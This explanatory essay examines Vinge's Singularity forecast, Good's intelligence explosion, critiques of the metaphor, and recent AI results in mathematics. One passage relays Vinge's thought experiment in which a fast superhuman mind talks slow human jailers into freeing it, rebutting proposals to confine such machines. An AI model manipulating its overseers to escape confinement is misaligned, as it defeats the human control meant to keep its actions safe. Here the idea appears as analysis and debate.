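# The technological Singularity: prediction or metaphor, and what the mathematical arguments against it show

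## What did Vinge claim in 1993?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than human intelligence, after which people's present ideas about the future would no longer hold. The term in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni* as his first piece in print on the subject. Most later writers cite a paper he presented in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In its abstract, he claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that.

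### Four routes and one trend

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins with four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. These routes are not fully independent, though Vinge takes their number as a further reason for confidence. By his own account, the first three depend on better computer hardware. In a 2003 note added to the reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he concedes that the biological route does too, indirectly. A long halt in hardware progress would therefore hurt all four.

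Vinge thought that improving people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. If that pair counts as a superhuman intelligence, the event he predicted had already happened when he spoke. He plainly meant something more, but the essay gives no threshold for what counts as superhuman.

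Vinge based the date in his forecast largely on his observation that computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for several decades. *The Coming Technological Singularity* cites *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for this trend. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the electronic switches that do the calculating) on a chip doubles about every two years.

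Moore's law describes exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage each year, here about 41 per cent. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. If engineers start with 1,000 transistors on a chip and add another 1,000 every two years, the chip has 6,000 after ten years and 16,000 after thirty. If they double the number every two years, it has 32,000 after ten years and almost 33 million after thirty. Even with doubling, the number is finite at every future date.

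Predicting a date for superhuman intelligence from hardware trends requires knowing how much computing a brain does, and in 1993 nobody knew. Vinge reports on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about twenty years, in 2012, and the second in about sixty-six, in 2058. Most participants agreed with Moravec, who expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

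Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", a window that fits almost exactly inside Moravec's range. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had reminded him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. The forecast is still odd, because it gives firm dates but no probability, only a statement about what would surprise Vinge. In his 2003 notes, he still thought the range reasonable.

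Vinge knew that a computer as powerful as a brain would not necessarily be a mind. In 1993 he expected many false starts in developing the software, so that intelligent machines would arrive only once hardware was well beyond the brain's power. He also allowed that, if the brain's power turned out to be vastly greater than supposed, hardware progress might level off early in the 2000s and the Singularity might never come. By 2003 he considered software the strongest argument against the Singularity, because people might have all the computing power they needed and never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, which means that each doubling in hardware improves software by the same fixed amount. If hardware doubled every two years for thirty years, it would become some 33,000 times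 better, while software would advance by only fifteen equal steps. Software would then improve linearly while hardware improved exponentially. Nobody has shown that this law holds, but the step from hardware to intelligence is still an assumption, and steady progress in hardware is not evidence for it.

Vinge did not think politics would prevent the Singularity. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it merely leaves it to somebody else.

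### The runaway

Vinge argues that progress will be much faster once an intelligence greater than ours drives it. He sees no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale.

He supports this with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster still would be as far removed from the human past as humans are from other animals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye". He mentions a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the main events take only hours.

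Human thought did make invention much faster than natural selection, so the analogy is good evidence for a single jump in speed. It is poor evidence that one jump leads to the next, because human thought did not lead people to produce better human brains at shorter and shorter intervals. Engineers today work with much the same brain as the people who painted caves, so the claim of repeated jumps needs other support.

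Vinge calls the process an "exponential runaway", but the growth he describes is faster than exponential, because its doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant.

Vinge left open how much faster progress would become. In 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Both count as the Singularity in his sense, but people could plan for a soft takeoff and could do very little about a hard one. The economist Robin Hanson had already pressed him on the question of speed. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited thirty-four people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians mailing list. In one message Hanson restated the argument from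 evolution as the claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He doubted that this agrees with the measures economists use, such as growth in world product. Even if it were right, he added, Vinge's timing would not follow without a figure for how steeply progress rises with processor speed, which the 1993 essay does not give.

Vinge concludes that this runaway would lead to a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is why he calls the event the Singularity.

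### What he took from von Neumann and from Good

Vinge names two predecessors. One is the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

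That sentence is the only evidence, and it is Ulam's summary. He quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before it, on how the interests of humanity may change, but puts no quotation marks around this one. The word "singularity" may therefore be von Neumann's or Ulam's. Vinge correctly introduces the passage as a paraphrase, but then remarks that von Neumann "even uses the term", which Ulam's text does not establish.

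More importantly, Vinge read von Neumann as describing normal progress, in which people invent more every year, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

Vinge took the mechanism from the other predecessor, the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence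 far behind.

Good's argument starts from the best machine that people can design. If that machine is a far better designer than people are, its best design should be better than theirs, which is the machine itself. This works only if a better machine is possible with the means available. The argument also leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long the work would take. Good gives no timetable for the explosion; Vinge added the ever shorter intervals.

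Good expected the result to be useful. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. He proposed that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world he put at £100 billion or more. Vinge answers that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He says Good caught the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

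This is a little unfair to Good, who wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also came closer to Vinge's conclusion than the essay suggests. Vinge quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century, but ends the quotation partway through a sentence. Good went on to say that an intelligence explosion would follow and transform society "in an unimaginable way". So in 1965 Good had already predicted a date, an explosion and an unimaginable future, though not the ever shorter intervals. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

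### A faster mind and a better mind

Vinge distinguishes two meanings of "greater than human" in his reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in your house with only a narrow channel to your jailers, who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you is about half a minute for them. Over several years of your time, you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that got you out.

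The prisoner in this story is an ordinary human mind running fast, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which greater speed alone cannot produce. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of canine life. He admits that he cannot say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, only that the difference seems profound.

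Vinge later applied the distinction to uploads, copies of human brains that run as software. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge (1998) wrote that uploads in their most conservative form would be only weakly superhuman. The outside world would see a kind of superhumanity, but the uploaded people would not have become much greater within.

The distinction exposes a gap in the essay. Vinge argues that progress will speed up because machines will simulate faster than people, just as people simulate faster than natural selection. But his claim that we cannot understand what comes afterwards requires minds that differ from ours in kind. An upload that thinks a million times faster than its original would be hard to keep up with, but its thoughts would be human thoughts, and a patient reader could follow them one by one. To reach incomprehensible minds,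 Vinge needs the fast minds to invent better minds, so this claim also depends on the runaway.

### Three claims under one name

Vinge's readers soon found that they were arguing about different things. Hanson, who had set up the 1998 debate to get a focused discussion, gave up. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes his complaint that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on the same risks, assigns the first to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates from growth curves, the second to Vinge and the third to Good.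 These schools fit the three men better than they fit the 1993 essay, which includes both an intelligence explosion and an event horizon, and also gives a date.

The essay is easier to test when divided into the three claims that would have to be true for it to be right. The arrival claim is that technology will produce an intelligence greater than human intelligence by a stated date, which Vinge put at 2030. The runaway claim is that this intelligence will produce a still greater one, which will produce another, and so on, faster and faster. The horizon claim is that people living before the event cannot foresee what comes after it.

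ARRIVAL can be true while RUNAWAY is false. For example, geneticists following Vinge's biological route might raise a few children by 2030 who outthink everyone else alive. If the only way to do better is to raise another generation, each improvement takes about twenty years, and the interval does not shrink. RUNAWAY can also be true while ARRIVAL is false. If the first superhuman machine appears in 2090 and redesigns itself within a month, Good was right about the mechanism but Vinge was wrong about the date.

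HORIZON can be false even if ARRIVAL is true. Finney (1998), a contributor to the Extropians debate, pointed out that ants can predict some things about people, although human mental life is far beyond them. People might likewise predict some of a superhuman intelligence's behaviour without understanding its thoughts. HORIZON can also be true without any superhuman intelligence, if ordinary inventions accumulate so fast that all forecasts fail. Von Neumann seems to have had roughly this future in mind.

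Vinge himself did not always hold the claims at full strength. In the 1998 message Vinge boiled his position down to two propositions. Superhuman intelligence appears to be "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The years 2005 and 2030 are missing from this version, and RUNAWAY has no place of its own in it, although in the same message he bet on a very hard takeoff as the likeliest outcome. (A failure to master software complexity, and so no Singularity, came second.)

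HORIZON has softened the most. It went from the absolute statement that our models must be discarded to "less understandable", which is a matter of degree and leaves room for forecasts that are partly right. Vinge's own speculation fits the milder version. The later pages of the 1993 essay describe minds that merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate far faster than human speech, even though their world was supposed to be beyond all our models. In 1998 he cheerfully admitted that he liked to speculate about what came after the Singularity, usually once he had acknowledged that he had no business doing so.

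## What is the word "singularity" a metaphor for?

HORIZON, the claim that people living before the event cannot foresee what comes after it, draws more on the word "singularity" than ARRIVAL or RUNAWAY does. Mathematicians and physicists used the word in several senses long before Vinge, and only some of those senses concern the limits of prediction.

### Infinities, black holes and broken models

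In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it exceeds any given number before x reaches 0, where it is undefined. The physicist Richard Jones (2015), in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, writes the same function in terms of time, as 1/(t − t₀), where t₀ is a date. The size of a quantity that followed this curve would grow without limit as the date approached, whereas exponential growth, as in Moore's law, stays finite at every date.

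A function can also have a singularity without going anywhere near infinity. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, falls at a steady slope of −1 until x = 0 and rises at a slope of +1 from there on. At the corner its value is 0, but its slope has no value. The function sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as x approaches 0 and never settles. ("Essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, is also a technical term. It means a point near which a function of complex numbers neither settles on a value nor simply grows without limit. Nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that either man meant it technically.)

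In physics, singularities occur in theories. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives space-time an infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole. Jones suspects that such infinities mark the places where a theory no longer applies and physics that nobody yet understands takes over. He gives an example from his own field, the study of long chain molecules called polymers. Sam Edwards, who founded the field, treated polymers as threads that wriggle at every scale. His theory works very well for anything larger than an atom, but it also produces infinities because it ignores the fact that real polymers consist of atoms and do not wriggle below that size.

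A black hole's event horizon is the surface from which nothing can return, not even light. It surrounds the singularity at the centre, where general relativity fails, and lies about three kilometres from it if the hole has the mass of the Sun. General relativity works well at the horizon. According to the theory, an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The horizon matters to people outside because they cannot see past it.

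### Which meaning Vinge had in mind

In *Omni* in 1983, Vinge wrote that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison depends on nobody being able to see in, which is a property of a black hole's horizon rather than its centre. He was thinking partly of a problem for fiction writers like himself. He wrote that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 2001 he recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982, and explained it without reference to physics, saying that once the creative impetus no longer comes from people, the results are "in some sense unknowable".

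Vinge's 1993 essay drops the black hole and uses several other images. When he says that our models must be discarded, he is describing the breakdown of a theory. He says science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which is a horizon. He also compares the approach of the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, the sudden jump in pressure that a supersonic aircraft causes in the air. In the usual idealised equations, the pressure jumps directly from one finite value to another, so a shock is a singularity without an infinity. This suits his event better than a black hole does, because the change is abrupt but finite, and the air ahead of the aircraft is undisturbed until the shock arrives.

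During the 1998 mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Michael Lorrey proposed that the Singularity is really a horizon, which recedes as people advance, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" implies that the same traveller carries on past it. His counterexample was a four-cell embryo that grows into a child. One could describe the child as merely an enhanced embryo, but it is hardly the same traveller.

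Vinge explained his choice of word most fully in two talks in 2005. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he drew analogies with mathematics and physics, and added that nothing need become infinite. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) states the analogies more clearly. A mathematical singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost", such as the corner of |x|. In the physical sense, the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. A third explanation, followed by a smiley, was "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

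Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, defined the event without using mathematics or physics, as the creation of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He compared minds, saying that what follows is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Vinge's argument in these texts never depends on a quantity becoming infinite, so the correct observation that exponential curves stay finite does not refute him.

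### The case for dropping the word

Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, thinks the word was an appalling mistake. He points out that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so no point is singular. Growth that reached infinity at some date would deserve the name, but hardly any futurist defends that idea when pressed. They turn to the black hole as a comparison instead, but cannot decide whether they mean a horizon nobody can see past or a place where theories fail. Tyler also complains that Vinge never defined his terms. The 2005 talks do define the word, but in two ways at once, which only partly meets this complaint. Tyler would rather return to Good's "intelligence explosion", because explosions also begin with exponential growth and eventually die down.

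Jones also regards the word as a metaphor, one that owes a great deal to religious ideas about the end of the world, and suggests leaving metaphors to creative writers. Bruce Sterling, who is a creative writer, was no less critical. In *The Singularity* (2004), he said that people who leave the word "intelligence" undefined find it very easy "to divide by zero".

Blake Elias objects that scientists can discard a model even if it has no singularity. If a function has no value at some point, a model built on it makes no prediction there, and scientists have to give the model up, at least for that point. But they also discard models because they have found a more accurate or simpler one, or because the old one turned out to be badly wrong somewhere. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, gave a finite prediction for the orbit of Mercury, but it was off by about a hundredth of a degree per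 century, and physicists eventually replaced the theory. If Vinge meant only that our models will fail, he was predicting something that has happened many times.

Elias suggests watching instead for the point at which technology would keep working and improving if all humans disappeared. At present, he notes, data centres would rust and driverless cars would run out of charge. This event is easier to define than "singularity", but it is not what Vinge meant. A superhuman machine that relied on people to run its power station would satisfy ARRIVAL but fail Elias's test.

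All these objections concern the label. A metaphor can still name a real event if someone states separately what the event is. Astronomers do not think the Big Bang was an explosion in the ordinary sense, and nobody takes this as an argument against the expansion of the universe. The philosopher David Thorstad gives such a statement of the singularity hypothesis. In his version, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which then grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, and the result is a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". "Discontinuity" is also a mathematical term, but his definition would lose little without it.

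This defence works for ARRIVAL and RUNAWAY, which Vinge could have put forward without using the word "singularity". It works less well for HORIZON, because comparisons with a black hole or a flatworm don't establish what people will be unable to predict, or how badly they will fail.

### What could anyone predict?

In its strongest form, HORIZON means that nobody living before the event can predict anything about the world after it. This claim is consistent with any later world, whether the machines build a paradise, leave a ruin or ignore us. If the predictions of a forecaster from before the event kept coming true, that might seem to count against the claim, but its defenders could always attribute the success to luck.

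Vinge did not consistently believe that the Singularity makes the future unpredictable. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that people could make the outcome less hostile by setting the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that the right push may not be obvious. This makes sense only if people can at least partly foresee which conditions lead to better results. In April 2005, he compared his speculation to a tadpole's views on wetlands management, but then said that plenty of unpleasant jobs would very likely remain for minds of about human intelligence. In 2007, he thought that space settlement would probably be important after the Singularity too. Sterling also predicted that people living afterwards would not feel "post" anything and would find most of their world banal.

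The milder version of HORIZON, on which prediction becomes harder, is more believable, but it leaves open what becomes harder to predict. Tyler points out that prediction does not fail for everything at one date, because small uncertainties grow at different speeds in different systems. Meteorologists can forecast the weather only a couple of weeks ahead, while astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national output. The economist's forecast for that world might be quite accurate, even though a novelist could not write about it.

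Much of that debate was about whether economics and natural selection would still constrain what follows. Hal Finney, who had argued that even ants can predict some things about people, suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might similarly let people predict some things about superhuman minds. If many agents compete for the same energy and materials, and some leave more copies of themselves than others, people can predict that the ones that are good at spreading will become common, without understanding their thoughts. The argument requires real competition, however, because a single agent in control of everything could suppress its rivals and decide for itself how much to grow.

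The participants in the economic argument disagreed about what to measure. Finney proposed counting total brainpower, human and computer together, and expected computers to make up most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at the rate of the time, even after it came to dominate the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years, compared with roughly every twenty years then. This is a definite forecast for the far side of Vinge's wall, and it is more useful than a claim that nothing can be known because it can be wrong. Finney also wondered whether economic growth was the right measure, since laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had been true for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky made fun of everyone in a mock-biblical summary, in which each participant sees the Singularity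 in the terms of his own profession. To the mathematician Vinge it is self-referential and therefore unknowable, and to the economist Hanson it proceeds at "a rapid but knowable pace".

Chess shows how both could be partly right. If you play a much stronger opponent, you cannot work out all her moves in advance, because then you could play them yourself and be as strong as she is. But you can predict that she will win. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As her lead grows, you understand her moves less but can be surer of the result. You also know that her bishops will stay on their own colours and that neither of you will finish with more pieces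 than you started with.

This refutes the strong version of HORIZON, because it shows that you can be unable to predict what a better mind will do and still predict how things will turn out. It is weaker evidence that people could predict the world after the Singularity. You can forecast the result of the game because you know that your opponent wants to win, the rules bind you both, and her earlier games have given her a rating. The first superhuman intelligence would have no record against opponents of its own strength. People also might not know what it wanted, in which case predicting that it would get what it wanted would tell them little about the outcome.

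### Faith and prophecy

Other critics object to how people come to believe in the Singularity. Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the expectation of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Judaeo-Christian beliefs about the apocalypse, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Vinge did little to hide the resemblance, ending his 1993 essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it passes beyond our comprehension.

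If Geraci is right, the idea's popularity in the West is poor evidence for it, since people might have believed it whatever the state of computing. But that is not evidence against the idea, because a belief held for bad reasons can still be true.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, go further and call believers fideists, people who rest a belief on faith instead of reasons. They find no support for the Singularity in either rational argument or observation. They add that even religious believers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought fideism little more than wishful thinking. Their charge rests entirely on the supposed lack of evidence, not on how people hold the belief. It is also too sweeping. Good gave an argument with premises one can dispute, and Vinge based his date on measured progress in hardware. Both arguments have gaps, but someone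 convinced by a weak argument has reasoned badly rather than believed on faith.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which he had heard about as a child and which had not arrived. His argument is a good answer to anyone who argues from imagination alone, but it doesn't show that the Singularity will also fail to happen, because people imagined landing on the Moon before they did it.

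Christian Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* quotes Pinker's remark but makes a different complaint, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history has laws of development, and that whoever discovers them can predict the future scientifically. Perone thinks futurists treat exponential curves as laws of this kind. He says explicitly that he objects only to the claim that their predictions are science, not to the predictions themselves. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Transistor counts, for example, double while companies can pay for new factories and engineers can find ways to shrink the parts, and no law of history guarantees that they will.

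Vinge's writing on the Singularity is only sometimes historicist. In 1993 he called it "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, which is a plainly historicist claim. By April 2005 he was advising his audience not to accept "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios. His 2007 talk is mostly about futures in which it never comes, including one set in 2040 in which elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

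## Which parts of the claim can be tested, and how do they stand?

A forecast of the Singularity can be late only if it gives a date. The elderly nerds in Vinge's 2007 talk can ask where the Singularity is because somebody told them when to expect it. Older predictions about artificial intelligence show that a date alone doesn't make a forecast testable.

### What a testable forecast needs

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, rightly lists this forecast as false. The forecast could be tested because it gave a deadline for an event that any chess player would recognise, and anyone could check the result without relying on the forecasters' judgement. In 1968 the best programs still played well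 below master level, and the computer Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion until 1997.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He didn't say how to recognise a substantial solution or who would judge it. The website's compilers count him as wrong from 1997, but only because they defined a generation as thirty years.

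One superhuman machine would confirm the claim that machines will surpass people some day, but the claim has no deadline, so no number of years without such a machine can refute it. Karl Popper, from whom Perone took the complaint about historicism, held that a scientific claim must rule out something people could observe. This claim doesn't, though it may still be true.

Vinge's prediction that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 can be tested. None existed by 2005, so the lower bound held. If none exists by the end of 2030, the upper bound will have failed, even if one is built in 2035. Nobody will be able to say how badly it failed, because he gave no probability.

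Each year of Vinge's window that passes without the Singularity also lowers the chance that it will come by 2030. Suppose someone in 1993 gave it a 90 per cent chance of falling within the window, spread evenly over the twenty-six years. If the first twenty-two pass without it, only 13.8 of those 90 percentage points are left for 2027 to 2030, against 10 for later or never. The chance that it still comes by 2030 is then 13.8/23.8, or 58 per cent. This calculation leaves out progress in AI during the same years, which is evidence in the other direction and may well outweigh the effect of the elapsed years.

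Vinge's ideas about the speed of the Singularity make the forecast harder to judge. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, wrote that a hard takeoff would come "without obvious precursors". If he was right, a lack of warning signs in 2026 would be little evidence against a takeoff in 2027. He allowed that in a soft takeoff, people might disagree about when it began and ended. Observers might therefore live through one without agreeing that it had happened.

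### The signs Vinge named

Vinge suggested some signs to watch for. In 1993 he expected automation to take over ever higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite. This has happened only in part. AI systems have reached higher-level tasks, including research mathematics, but jobs have changed much less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, and sees no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

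Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even radical ones would soon become commonplace. This is too vague to test, because he did not say whether an idea has spread once people can download it or only once they understand it. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once, most of them the work of an AI model. If being available to download is enough, this could count as a very fast spread of ideas. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

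Edelson's law is harder to test. In one of Vinge's versions, the number of inventions that people could make but don't grows exponentially, and nobody can count inventions that haven't been made. *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) lists the law among possible symptoms of technology levelling off, yet in 2007 Vinge attributed the same effect to "breakneck acceleration" that human minds cannot keep up with. Observing the effect therefore wouldn't show whether technology was levelling off or accelerating.

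Vinge's signs of failure are more concrete. In 2005 he listed software bloat with diminishing payoff, enormous project failures, hardware demand that no longer keeps up with Moore's law, and software too weak to support research on new hardware. By 2007 he had linked most of these in a causal chain. In that scenario, projects meant to exploit better computers fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers then stop wanting hardware that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and materials research stagnates, partly for lack of new computers.

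Failed projects alone would not show that this has begun, because large software projects were already failing in 2007, when Vinge pointed to the FBI, air traffic control and the IRS, the American tax authority. The evidence would have to be a failure rate that rises as hardware improves, and Vinge gave no initial rate for comparison.

The failures have at least one major exception. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof, worked out with the company's AI model Claude, that consists of 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, all of which compile without errors. In April 2005 Vinge distinguished programs that people can verify mathematically from "Mongo Projects", his name for very large ones with vague or incomplete specifications. He guessed that verification would remain confined to extremely constrained applications. A mathematical proof has an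 exact specification and is about as constrained as an application can be, so this success provides little evidence about the projects that worried him.

The evidence on demand is much clearer. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Revenue is not a count of chips, but customers plainly want what the hardware does, which is the opposite of Vinge's story. If materials research stalls anyway, it will be for a reason other than weak demand. The sign about research software is harder to score directly, because Vinge never said how much help from software would be too little.

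Some of his other signs would appear whether or not the Singularity was coming. In 2007 he imagined excellent audio-visual entertainment with "nothing transcendental" behind it, and no general assemblers (machines that would build things from molecules). People already have the entertainment and still lack the assemblers, but the same would be true three years before the Singularity.

### Has greater than human intelligence arrived?

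Good's standard covers all intellectual activities, so a machine falls short if the best people are still better than it at even one.

AI has become much better at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems with known answers, assembled by the research institute Epoch AI. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, which leaves little room to measure further progress with this test. Todd had also suspected that AI might find it much easier to solve problems with known answers than to produce new ideas. The proofs announced in autumn 2026 are more direct evidence on that question.

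Many of these proofs came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. People still have to check that this statement matches the problem they care about.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the best-checked of the famous results. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of the function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis,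 and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checking programs in different languages accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these programs took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof. That connection matters little, because other people compiled the same files and got the same export. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

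Very few people now doubt the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not accepted the proof yet. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the institute chose in 2000. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions continue.

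The other results are less certain. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can develop a singularity, in the mathematical sense, in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a stronger result, but its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when they posted it.

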